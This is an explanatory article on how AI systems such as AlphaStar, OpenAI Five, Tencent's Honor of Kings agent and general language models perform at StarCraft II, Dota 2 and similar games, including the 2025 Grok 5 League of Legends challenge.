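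AlphaStar did not beat the best players either. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Nature that it was the strongest system so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". DeepMind nevertheless considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft project complete. On a later AI Impacts page, Korzekwa (2020) dated the arrival of superhuman play to 2018. That date makes sense only if one accepts the conditions of the December matches, including AlphaStar's bursts of speed.

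### Systems after AlphaStar

Later researchers tried to match AlphaStar with much less computing. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an openly released agent that plays Zerg and was trained with a similar league and some hand-written rules. Its developers tested it against master and grandmaster players. *SCC* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called StarCraft Commander that needed about a tenth of the computation and beat top professionals at a live event. According to Huang and colleagues, however, StarCraft Commander had no limit on actions per minute and was far faster than its human opponents, which was also the main objection to AlphaStar's first matches.

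Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent built ROA-Star, the system that has probably gone furthest. It kept AlphaStar's league and addressed two weaknesses. The researchers had found that AlphaStar's exploiters gradually stopped finding anything to exploit as the main agent improved. ROA-Star therefore gave some exploiters a specific strategy to practise. Some of these perfected openings that already worked well for the main agent, while others practised openings that the main agent executed poorly.

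The other change encouraged scouting. A separate network learned from human games to guess the opponent's hidden buildings, units and research from what was visible. Every 30 seconds, the training system gave the agent extra reward if the guess had become more accurate. The agent could therefore learn to scout from rewards during the game, whereas AlphaStar had only the final result to learn from. After five days of training, opponent modelling, which includes this reward, raised the win rate against one attack from 22% to 52%.

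ROA-Star trained for 50 days. Each agent used 64 graphics processors and 2,400 simultaneous games, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000. It then played four professionals, and three of them agreed to 20 games each so that they would have time to look for weaknesses:

| Opponent | Rank among Protoss professionals | ROA-Star's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3–2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
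| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |

The long series are better evidence about repeated play than anything DeepMind published. ROA-Star started well against all three opponents and did worse as they learned its habits, but none of them found a strategy that beat it consistently. Huang and colleagues call the system superhuman, which is hard to reconcile with its drawn series against players ranked 19th and 39th. The win over herO is more impressive, but an evenly matched player would win at least three of five games half the time.

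These results come closer than AlphaStar's to the survey's standard of beating the best players in half of all games. But they cover only Protoss against Protoss, with league training on a single map, and ROA-Star also used unit data instead of video. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the milestone for StarCraft II.

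## Has AI beaten professionals at League of Legends or games like it?

Specialised AI systems have beaten professionals at two games with the same format as League of Legends. OpenAI's system won at Dota 2 in 2019, and a system from the Chinese company Tencent won at Honor of Kings, a mobile game, in 2020. In both cases, the teams could choose from only a fraction of the game's characters. No AI is known to have beaten professionals at League itself.

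### What a team game adds to StarCraft

Five teammates must coordinate in a MOBA, which also makes learning harder. When a team wins a fight, the credit may belong to the hero (Dota 2's word for a character) who attacked, the one who healed the attacker, or the one who kept two enemies busy on the far side of the map.

Before each match the teams take turns choosing heroes, in a phase called the draft. Every hero has different abilities, and a hero's usefulness depends on the other nine. With a pool of n heroes, the number of possible match-ups is

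C(n, 10) × C(10, 5),

which is the number of ways to pick ten heroes and then split them into two teams. A pool of 17 gives 4.9 million match-ups and a pool of 40 gives 214 billion. League's pool of more than 160 gives over 5 × 10¹⁷. No player can practise more than a sliver of these, so players have to learn what each hero does in general and apply it to combinations they have never met.

The companies behind these games also regularly release updates that change characters, items and sometimes the map. People can read the list of changes and adjust, but a neural network takes a fixed list of inputs, so it may not run on the new version if the update has added new ones.

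### How OpenAI Five played

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, which received information through the game's programming interface rather than from the screen. The interface gave it about 16,000 values at a time, such as the position and health of each unit, and left out anything hidden by the fog of war. A human player could find nearly all of this information, but only by moving around the map and opening menus, while OpenAI Five received it all at once. Berner and colleagues chose this input because they wanted to study strategy more than vision, and because rendering the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed.

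OpenAI Five acted up to 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Each time, it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. It took 217 milliseconds on average to react to something new. People take about 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests and probably longer in a real match, so the system had a modest advantage in speed.

Five copies of the same recurrent neural network, which had 159 million adjustable parameters, each controlled one hero. Each copy carried its own memory from one moment to the next. The copies received almost the same observations, plus an input that indicated which hero to control, and shared some of what they had computed from those observations before choosing their actions.

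The copies of OpenAI Five that played together had the same information and had learned the same habits, so coordination was easier for them than it is for people. Human teammates look at different parts of the map, have to talk to each other, and may disagree about what to do.

Handwritten code set the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, selected which items to keep ready for use, and controlled the courier, which carries items from the shop. Berner and colleagues thought the system could eventually have done better by learning to do these things itself, but they saw no need to change the code once the system was winning.

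### Rewards and "team spirit"

OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, facing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. Unlike AlphaStar, it did not start by imitating people. Its developers used human games only to decide which items to vary during training.

Berner and colleagues put human knowledge into the rewards instead. A win was worth 5 points to each hero, but learning only from the results of 45-minute games would have been slow, so they added "shaped" rewards for things that players generally agree are good or bad. Dying cost a hero 1 point, each unit of gold was worth 0.006, and destroying a barracks, an important building in the enemy base, earned every teammate 6. They then subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense.

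Heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect far more rewards late in it, so the system could have learned to neglect the opening. To prevent this, Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3 points, well below the 5 points for victory. In a small experiment with no shaped rewards, an agent still learned to beat a handwritten program consistently, but it needed much more practice.

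A setting called team spirit, written τ, controlled how much of each reward a hero shared. If a hero earned ρᵢ itself and the five heroes earned ρ̄ on average, the hero's final reward was

rᵢ = (1 − τ) · ρᵢ + τ · ρ̄.

Suppose a hero dies while protecting its team and loses 1 point, and each of the other four gains 1 point as a result. The average is 0.6, so the hero that died receives:

- with τ = 0.3: 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.52
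- with τ = 1: 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

Training discourages the sacrifice at the lower setting and encourages it at the higher one. The final goal is for the team to succeed, but sharing every reward makes it hard for an untrained agent to learn whether its own actions helped. In short experiments, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very start, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. In the main training run, OpenAI gradually raised the setting from 0.3 to 1.

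Berner and colleagues also changed the training games to help the system discover useful tactics. One was killing Roshan, a powerful monster whose death gives a team a large advantage. Early versions of the system always lost to it and learned to stay away. The researchers gave Roshan a random amount of health, so that even weak teams sometimes killed it and learned that it was worth attacking. AlphaStar's developers faced a similar problem with strategies that only work after long practice, and relied on human games to solve it.

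### Ten months of training

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and, according to OpenAI (2019), played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. Berner and colleagues estimate that updating the network had taken 770 petaflop/s-days of computing by its most important match. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Updating the network was only about 30% of the cost, because the project also had to run the games and calculate the moves.

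Starting again after every change to the game or the network would have been too expensive. Berner and colleagues instead used a method they called surgery, which altered the network while keeping what it had learned. If a layer turns its inputs x into outputs Wx, for instance, and an update adds new inputs x′, the surgery gives those inputs a weight of zero:

Wx + 0 · x′ = Wx.

The altered network therefore plays exactly as before, and training can move the new weights away from zero if the inputs prove useful. Adding new actions needed more care. When the developers let the network decide when to pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, it chose badly at first, and its overall strategy adapted to games in which everyone misused the action. The developers solved this by introducing such changes in a few training games and slowly increasing the share.

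They performed more than 20 surgeries, one of which doubled the size of the network's memory. The method also let them switch to a new version of the game eight days before they played the world champions.

OpenAI later trained a new system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. Surgery had allowed the project to continue, but it seems to have left OpenAI Five weaker than training from scratch would have. Rerun's result also suggests that the version that played the champions was well short of the best these methods could achieve.

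### The losses of 2018 and the win over OG

The table shows OpenAI Five's games against strong opponents from August 2018 onwards, as Berner and colleagues list them.

| Date | Opponent | Wins and losses | Choice of heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Draft; the audience chose for the AI in the third game |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Draft |
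| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | Set in advance |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Set in advance twice, draft once |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Set in advance once, draft once, same heroes on both sides twice |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Draft, in reverse in one game |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Draft |

The first match was a good indication of how much the draft matters. The system won the series against players in the top 0.05% (OpenAI, 2018), but it lost the third game after the audience deliberately picked awkward heroes for it.

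The two defeats later that month came at The International, the game's annual world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. A third party had chosen the heroes, and the rules had recently become closer to those of a normal match. In earlier games, each of OpenAI Five's heroes had its own invulnerable courier bringing a constant supply of healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI had switched to a single, vulnerable courier only six days before, although it did not blame the losses on this. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, both teams also trapped the AI's heroes in situations the system had not learned to escape.

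OpenAI attributed the system's later improvement mainly to eight times more training. On 13 April 2019 it became the first AI to beat the reigning world champions of an esport, defeating OG in games of 38 and 21 minutes.

However, both teams had to choose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117, and could not use a few items that let one player control several units. The Register (2019) criticised the match as a simpler and more restricted version of Dota 2. The small pool gave OpenAI Five an advantage in the draft, since it had trained only with these heroes and could calculate its chances in all 4.9 million match-ups beforehand. At each turn it picked the hero that would give it the best chance of winning if the opponents made their best reply. OG's first choice in the opening game raised the system's estimate of its chances of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%. The estimate came from games between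 copies of the system, so it may not be accurate against people, but it suggests that OG was at a disadvantage before play began.

### Could people learn to beat it?

OG had little time to study its opponent in two games. From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against the system online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing and sometimes straight after a bad draft. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

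Players of any skill level could take part, so the high win rate is less impressive than it looks, and the defeats are more informative. Only 29 teams beat the system, but they won 42 games in total, so some had found methods that worked more than once. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams had winning streaks of three to ten games. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so a team that found a weakness could use it again.

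Players could also join OpenAI Five as teammates. The system had trained only with copies of itself, and OpenAI was surprised that it could play alongside people. The commentator Sheever recalled that a hero it controlled "gave his life for me at some point". This is some evidence that it had learned to cooperate without relying on identical teammates, although OpenAI called the ability "rudimentary".

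### The problem of more heroes

OpenAI had tried to enlarge the pool of heroes. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the system played the new ones at about the level of the top 5% of players. This was well below professional standard, so OpenAI left the new heroes out of the match with OG.

Berner and colleagues were nevertheless optimistic, because early in training a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20% compared with a pool of 17. They warned that the slowdown could get worse later in training, and work at Tencent soon suggested that this was a serious concern.

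### Honor of Kings

Tencent's Honor of Kings closely resembles League of Legends. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* describes it as simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map, fewer abilities per hero and shorter games.

Tencent began with one-against-one matches between heroes, which require precise control but no teamwork. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that used 600,000 processor cores and gathered about 500 years of experience a day for each hero.

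*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the full five-player system, which could play 40 of the game's 101 heroes. Tencent's researchers first tried OpenAI's approach of choosing heroes at random for every training game. A system trained this way on 40 heroes had not reached a steady level after 480 hours, and it was rated 400 Elo points below a system trained on ten. At that difference, the weaker side should win about one game in eleven.

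They then divided the training into stages, beginning with small problems:

1. They split the 40 heroes into four groups of ten. Within each group, one fixed team of five played another, and a separate "teacher" network learned to play both sides. Records of human games helped the researchers to choose evenly matched teams.
2. They trained one larger "student" network to copy all four teachers. The student played in the teachers' games, and training brought its choice of actions and its estimates of who was winning closer to theirs. This technique is called distillation.
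3. The student continued to train by self-play with random teams from all 40 heroes.

The three stages took 144, 48 and 144 hours, or two weeks in total. The student could already play every hero competently when the last stage began, so it only had to learn how the heroes work in new combinations. In the random method, a hero had to learn its own abilities while its teammates and opponents were still learning theirs.

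Tencent also couldn't use OpenAI's method for the draft, because the larger pool created too many match-ups to calculate in advance. Instead, it trained a small network on 30 million self-play samples to predict the winner from the ten heroes alone. A search program then explored promising sequences of choices, much as a Go program explores moves. Teams drafted this way won 68% of their games against teams drafted by a simpler method that always chose the heroes with the best general record.

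### Tencent's results

Professional teams played the system every week from February to April 2020. Tencent encouraged them to use their best heroes from the pool and to try different strategies. The system won 40 of 42 matches, or 95%. The confidence interval for its true win rate is 84% to 99%.

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares this with OpenAI Five's eight wins in eight matches, but leaves out the system's defeats in 2018. In the games against professionals that Berner and colleagues list, OpenAI Five won 13 and lost 4.

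In May 2020, Tencent added the system to the public game for five days, but only players near the highest rank could face it. They could try as often as they liked, and anyone who won received an honorary title and in-game rewards. The AI won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%, so it was beatable but rarely lost. This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's public event, because the opponents were all very good and had a reason to keep looking for weaknesses.

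Speed doesn't seem to explain the wins. The system averaged 80.5 actions a minute, compared with 80.3 for top players, and it played at very high speeds for about the same share of the game. It took 193 milliseconds to respond. Like OpenAI Five, though, it received thousands of values directly from the game instead of looking at the screen, so it never had to spend time finding information.

The AI also seldom followed the common human strategy of sending particular types of hero to each of the three lanes at the start. A professional coach called the way it divided resources "a bit weird but effective" and said copying parts of this approach brought his team slightly more gold and experience in some phases of the game.

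### What this means for League of Legends

These results make it very likely that a specialised system could beat professionals at League, at least with a limited pool of characters. League's format is almost the same as that of the games already played, and Tencent found a way to make larger pools manageable. A match under normal rules would be harder because League has four times as many characters as Tencent's system could play, and the developers would have to keep up with Riot's updates.

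They would also need access to the game. OpenAI used an interface that Valve provides for programming computer-controlled players, and Valve helped make it faster. Tencent used its own game. A laboratory that wanted to train on millions of League matches would probably need similar help from Riot.

International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* says that AI already does well at parts of League, such as controlling a character in simple test conditions or simulating drafts. That is far short of a five-against-five win over professionals, which no specialised system has achieved, perhaps simply because no well-funded laboratory has tried.

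### The Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk announced that he wanted xAI's then-unreleased Grok 5 to play the best human League team in 2026. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reported that, under his conditions, the model would have to watch the game through a camera, see no better than a person with normal vision, and react and click no faster than an average human.

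International Business Times instead describes the speed limit as that of a professional player. At that speed, Grok 5 could match its opponents in both speed and decisions. If it were limited to average speed, it would need better decisions to make up for being slower, because professionals are much faster than average.

Musk also said that Grok 5 would learn the game by reading instructions and experimenting. Outlook Respawn presented this as an attempt to show that AI can learn without training on a database of games, and as part of xAI's pursuit of AGI. But "experimenting" could involve any amount of practice. OpenAI Five also learned by experimenting, over 45,000 years of play. If xAI gave Grok 5 a similar amount of practice, the result would be another specialised system, although one that started from a general model. A win after a few hundred games would be much better evidence of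 general ability.

Playing through a camera would remove the direct access to game data that helped both OpenAI Five and Tencent's system. A general model would also have to choose its actions fast enough to keep up with the match, and large language models often respond slowly. The announcement left other conditions open, including whether Grok 5 would control all five characters and, if so, whether its copies could share information as OpenAI Five's did.

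T1, the South Korean team that had just won its third world championship in a row, accepted almost at once, replying "We are ready, R U?" (lolnow.gg, *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the "best human team"*, 2025). Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot, wrote "Let's Discuss :)", and the well-known American player Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok, as Sheep Esports reported. Asked about the match in December, T1's Lee Sang-hyeok, who plays as Faker and is widely considered the best League player ever, said that AI may have beaten humans at chess but that he believed his team could win.

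When Musk issued the challenge, Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date for Grok 5. In April 2026, International Business Times reported that the match still had no date. It also mentioned rumours, which xAI had not confirmed, that xAI was training on the Korean League server through anonymous accounts with very high win rates. No report of a match had been found by early December 2026, so there is still no known result from a general model playing League professionals under human limits.

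## How well do general language models play StarCraft?

The strongest general models of 2026 can beat every level of StarCraft II's built-in AI that plays by the normal rules. One of them has also written programs that beat the levels that cheat. In many of these games, ordinary code did much of the playing, such as placing buildings and moving individual soldiers. In 2024 a small language model lost all ten of its games against a professional, and the newer systems have faced only computer opponents.

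### From game state to command

The harness reads the state of the match through StarCraft II's programming interface and turns it into text for the language model. The text lists the player's resources (for example, "Minerals: 500"), units and buildings, and any enemies in view. The model receives this text with instructions and answers with a command such as "Build Cybernetics Core". A script then carries out the command by choosing a worker, finding a free place for the building and sending the worker there.

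The commands can be broad or narrow. With a broad command, such as an order to attack the enemy base, a script decides where each soldier walks and which enemy it shoots. Winning this way shows that the model can decide what to build and when to fight, but not that it can control soldiers in battle. With narrow commands, the model has to specify each soldier and its target, which is closer to what AlphaStar had to do.

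Most of the tests pit the model against the game's built-in AI, which has ten levels. Levels 1 to 7 follow the same rules as a human player. Level 8 can see through the fog of war, and levels 9 and 10 also gather resources faster than the rules allow. Researchers use different names for the same level (level 5 is "Hard" in some papers and "Harder" in others), so the numbers are less ambiguous. Level 7, which the game's menu calls Elite, still plays at an amateur standard. An early AlphaStar agent trained only to imitate human players beat it in most of their games.

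### TextStarCraft II and the older models

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TextStarCraft II, an early interface that lets a language model play by giving broad commands. The model chooses what to build, train and research, and when to scout or attack, while scripts handle placement and targeting. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a move away from micromanagement, the detailed control of units.

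Asking the model for a command at every step would be slow, so Ma and colleagues' program shortens each observation and combines K of them into one summary. The model then analyses both sides' positions and supplies K commands, which wait in a queue until the game can execute them.

The paper reports that most of the ten models it tested defeated level 5, but this means only that each won at least one game in 20. GPT-4 Turbo won 12 and GPT-3.5 won 11. Seven others won between one and nine, and Llama 2 70B could not produce usable commands.

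GPT-3.5's score depended heavily on the instructions in its harness. With a simple prompt, it won 12.5% of its games against level 4 and none against level 5. With a longer prompt that had it review its units, economy and technology before choosing, it won 84% and 50%. Both prompts used the same model, so the improvement didn't come from greater knowledge of StarCraft.

Some of the ten were small models that Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples from GPT-3.5's games. A model trained on all the games beat level 5 in 28 of 100 games, while one trained only on the best-managed quarter of GPT-3.5's wins did so in 54. These models count as specialised because of this training.

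One of these models, with only 1.8 billion adjustable numbers, also played people in real time. It won all ten games against a beginner, five of ten against a Gold player, and none against a grandmaster or a professional. Gold is the third-lowest of StarCraft II's seven ranked leagues, so a Gold player is roughly an average regular player. The Gold player was rated 2,556 and the grandmaster 5,001. Under the rating formula applied earlier to AlphaStar, the Gold player would have about one chance in 100,000 of beating the grandmaster in a game.

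Ma and colleagues describe the model as on a par with Gold-level players. They base this on ten games against one person, and the results are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. All the models in the study are several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

### Commands for individual units

*LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) let models control more of the game than earlier work had, by connecting them to the complete set of actions in PySC2, the software that DeepMind released for StarCraft research. The models could win complex scenarios but could not consistently make correct decisions. Without task-specific instructions, they invented facts and cooperated poorly.

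*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SC2Arena, which also uses narrow commands and covers all three races. The model names the unit, the action and the target in a fixed data format. A list doesn't easily show which units are close together, so the program lists each unit after its nearest neighbour. It also merges ordinary workers into a single entry to keep the text short.

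Shen and colleagues built an agent called StarEvolve to play through this interface. Its planner proposes a step in plain language, such as building a barracks, and its executor translates that step into exact commands. Each has a verifier that checks its output for mistakes, such as spending resources the player doesn't have, and sends faulty output back with an explanation.

They then fine-tuned the model on its own winning games. To find the actions worth copying, they scored each one by how much the player's position improved over the next 20 steps, or 30 seconds:

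score(aₜ) = Σₖ 0.95ᵏ · Σₘ [Vₘ(oₜ₊ₖ) − Vₘ(oₜ)], for k from 1 to 20.

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, and Vₘ is one measure of the player's position, such as the size of the army or the resources invested in buildings. The weight on the difference is 0.95 after one step and 0.36 after 20 steps. A plan that takes several minutes to produce results therefore gets credit only for what it changes in the first half-minute.

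In StarEvolve, the small model Qwen2.5-7B won 55% of its games against level 6 before this training and 72% after it. The share of its commands that the game could execute also rose, from 48% to 86%, which may explain part of the gain. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, won 73% without any fine-tuning.

A full match mixes strategy with a lot of routine work. In *HLSMAC*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with 12 short scenarios based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military tricks. In one scenario, 14 enemy units are attacking the player's undefended base, and the player's seven soldiers are too far away to save it. The solution is to march on the enemy's base. The attackers then turn back to defend it, and because some are faster than others, they arrive in small groups that the seven soldiers can beat.

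A language model has probably read about this stratagem, but it still has to recognise from the units' positions that the stratagem applies. Hong and colleagues tested 21 learning algorithms, as well as language models connected through LLM-PySC2, and concluded that the scenarios exposed the limits of current methods.

### Predicting the next five seconds

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, gave a language model a way to predict what an action will lead to before taking it, as human players often do. A second model, called StarWM, takes the current state and a proposed action and predicts the state five seconds later. They trained StarWM on about 50,000 examples from games played by a scripted program.

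The playing model proposes an action, StarWM predicts the result, and the playing model then confirms or changes its choice. In one example, the playing model proposed building a supply depot, which raises the limit on army size. StarWM predicted that building it would leave only 50 minerals while the player still had room for 18 more units. The playing model trained a worker instead.

The table shows win rates over 20 games in each setting, with two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

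| Built-in AI | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with StarWM | Qwen3-32B alone | Qwen3-32B with StarWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Level 6 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Level 7 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Twenty games are too few to trust any single cell. Over all three levels, though, the larger model's wins rose from 13 in 60 games to 28, which is unlikely to be chance. A further test with the smaller model against level 7 separated the benefit of prediction from the benefit of reconsidering. The model won none of 20 games when it answered once, one when it could reconsider, two when an untrained model made the prediction, and four when StarWM did. This order is consistent with better predictions helping, but the differences are only a game or two.

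StarWM predicted the player's own side well. Its average error for the progress of construction and research was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 24 or more for untrained models. For the positions of enemy units, it did slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change. A single observation contains little evidence about what the enemy is doing under the fog of war.

Win rates are also hard to interpret without knowing the harness. Qwen3-8B alone won 5% of its games against level 6 in this study, but Shen and colleagues report 45% for the same model at the same level inside StarEvolve. The maps and match-ups differed, so the harness may not account for the whole gap. Both studies used small or older models, so their results don't set a limit on what newer models can do.

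### What happens while the model thinks

StarCraft II advances 22.4 steps a second at the speed of competitive matches, so the game advances 224 steps during a ten-second model call. AlphaStar, which was capped at 22 actions in any five seconds, could have taken up to 44 actions in that time.

With Qwen3-8B and StarWM, each decision took 11.6 seconds on average, or about 260 game steps. The prediction covered only the next five seconds, so in a running game the predicted moment would have passed before the command arrived.

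Most of these benchmarks avoid the problem by pausing the game while the model answers. Zhang and colleagues paused it at each decision until the answer was ready, which they describe as the usual practice for language models in StarCraft II. SC2Arena seems to do the same, since its program requests a decision and waits for the answer before carrying it out. LLM-PySC2, which HLSMAC also uses for its language models, presumably pauses too, since it is one of the existing systems that Zhang and colleagues discuss. It sends the questions for several agents at once so that extra agents don't lengthen the wait.

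TextStarCraft II could run in real time with small models. The small model that played against people took 64 milliseconds for each of its steps, which is between one and two game steps. GPT-4 took 2.3 seconds, or about 50 game steps. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the large models of the time struggled to keep up, so the games those models played against the built-in AI probably included pauses.

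Pausing the game is reasonable for testing strategic judgement, but it removes the time pressure that was one of the reasons for choosing StarCraft. A win in a paused game therefore covers less of the original test.

### A fast model and a slow one

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the game running while its two models compute. JEV, a fast model that picks from a list of options, chooses each action with a median delay of 0.42 seconds, or about nine game steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes the plan, which covers decisions such as how many bases to build and when to attack. Writing each plan takes a median of 27.6 seconds, or about 618 game steps, and JEV follows the previous plan in the meantime. Scripts place the buildings and carry out the detailed orders.

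The system won all four of its games against levels 5 to 7, including two against level 7, with model fees averaging $3.71 per game. It then lost to level 8. Every game used the same map and the same pair of races, and the two wins in two games against level 7 are consistent with a true win rate as low as 16%. The results show that a current general model can direct a full game to a win without pauses, but not how often it would do so.

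JEV without a planner could not beat even level 2 within the 20-minute limit because it never saved enough for a second base. A second base costs 400 minerals, and the list of options contained only things the player could already afford. JEV kept buying smaller things and never had more than 335 minerals, so the second base never appeared on the list. When GPT-6 Astra planned a second base, the harness blocked less important purchases until the player had saved enough.

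Ma and colleagues also tested the two models in 105 small battles without scripted fighting. JEV chose an action for every unit, and the game waited until all the choices were ready. The system won seven battles. Units often had to wait for their weapons to recharge while enemies stood next to them, and a good player would use that time to step back. In 930 decisions where a unit could step back, it did so 63 times and kept attacking 794 times.

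The battle results suggest that the full-game wins depended a good deal on scripts for controlling the army. The battles don't fairly test GPT-6 Astra's control of units, because it wrote only one general plan for each battle map and left every individual move to JEV.

### A comparison with people

Matches between people and machines usually prompt disputes about whether one side had an unfair advantage in speed or information. *RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by giving people the same interface as the models. It used Beyond All Reason, a free real-time strategy game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II. Players received pictures of the map and a text description, and normally gave orders once per minute of game time. The game paused while they decided, so fast reactions gave no advantage.

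The models sorted their units into groups and gave each group a route with conditional instructions, while the game's own code handled aiming and pathfinding. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best of eight models, most of them released in 2026. The table compares its win rates with people's against the easiest and hardest of three levels of built-in AI. Computer players filled the other places in the team games.

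| Match | Gemini 3.7 Flash, easiest | People, easiest | Gemini 3.7 Flash, hardest | People, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Two against two | 83% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Three against four | 17% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Four players, each alone | 20% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The model played 30 games in each setting and people played ten. The gap is too large for the small samples to explain, and it cannot come from reaction speed. The model did worst when it faced several opponents or had the smaller team. In those games its army was worth far less than an even share, which suggests it could not keep its forces alive when attacks came from more than one side.

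However, the design of the harness explains much of the result. Kim and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.7 Flash with methods adapted from earlier StarCraft projects. At the easiest level, it won 17% of one-against-one games with the summarising method from TextStarCraft II, 43% with the LLM-PySC2 agent and 100% with their own harness. At the middle level, removing its ability to control units in groups cut its win rate from 43% to 7%. People won every one-against-one game without such help, but a better harness could raise the models' scores further.

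The test also left out GPT-6 Astra and every Claude model. Several models from 2026 played worse than people with the same controls, but the strongest models might have done better if tested.

### Writing a program that plays

A model can avoid the delay by writing a program before the match. The program reads the game state and issues commands, as scripted StarCraft bots have done for years. It can respond within a fraction of a second because it doesn't call the model during play.

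*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that can write files, run them and read the results, on StarCraft. Each agent received a description of the game, access to the raw programming interface and an empty file, but no example code or ready-made framework for StarCraft programs. It could play unlimited test games, study what went wrong and revise its program until it decided to stop. The finished program then played 16 games on maps and starting conditions that the agent had not seen.

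In one session, the agent's program took 46,824 of the 48,000 steps allowed, about 35 minutes of play, to win a test game. Rather than just adjusting settings, the agent replayed the game with extra logging. It found that the army had no record of where the enemy's buildings were and was wandering around the map instead of searching for them. The agent added a systematic search by several squads, and the next attempt took 67% fewer steps. The final program won 14 of its 16 games.

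Results improved sharply with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8's programs won no games against level 7. Programs by Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, won 59% of their games at that level but none against level 10, which has the largest unfair advantages. GPT-6 Astra had three sessions at each level. Its programs won 12, 16 and 16 out of 16 games against level 7, and 16, 5 and 12 out of 16 against level 10.

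The best of the level-10 programs also won 59 of 60 games spread across all ten levels. Programs that the same model had developed against level 7 won at most one game in six against level 10, so a program's strength depended on the opponent it was developed against. The same model could produce a nearly useless or a perfect program from the same starting point, as the three scores at level 10 show.

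These are the strongest StarCraft II results for a general model among the studies described here, and people supplied very little of the strategy. But the standard is much lower than AlphaStar's. Specialised programs could already beat the cheating levels in 2018, according to a paper by Sun and colleagues that Huang and Xiao cite. These programs also played at machine speed and read raw game data instead of video of the screen.

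The model might also have recalled ideas from public StarCraft code. Huang and Xiao found some evidence against recall as a general explanation by testing models on a small dungeon game that they wrote and never published. Models that had to write a program for it in one attempt won at most 27% of their games, while access to the game raised success by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the skill came from experimenting, at least in that game. StarCraft is far better documented, so recall could have contributed more there.

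Once the match begins, a program written by GPT-6 Astra can adapt only in ways its code already allows. Human players look for a weakness and exploit it again in the next game, but the built-in AI doesn't. Grandmasters beat AlphaStar with early attacks that it failed to scout, and nobody has reported a similar test of GPT-6 Astra's programs.

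## Can a general model learn a game it was not trained on?

In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued that mastering one game reveals little about general intelligence. They proposed testing instead whether a system can learn a game it has never encountered in about the time a skilled person needs. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an account from NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, puts that time at perhaps tens of hours, without huge amounts of simulated play.

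Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes a more concrete version of this test, in which a system would have to win the 100 most popular games on Steam, an online shop for PC games, or on Apple's App Store. It could not train on any of them beforehand and would get only as much playing time as a person needs. Togelius and colleagues wrote that researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this. Musk has promised something similar for Grok 5.

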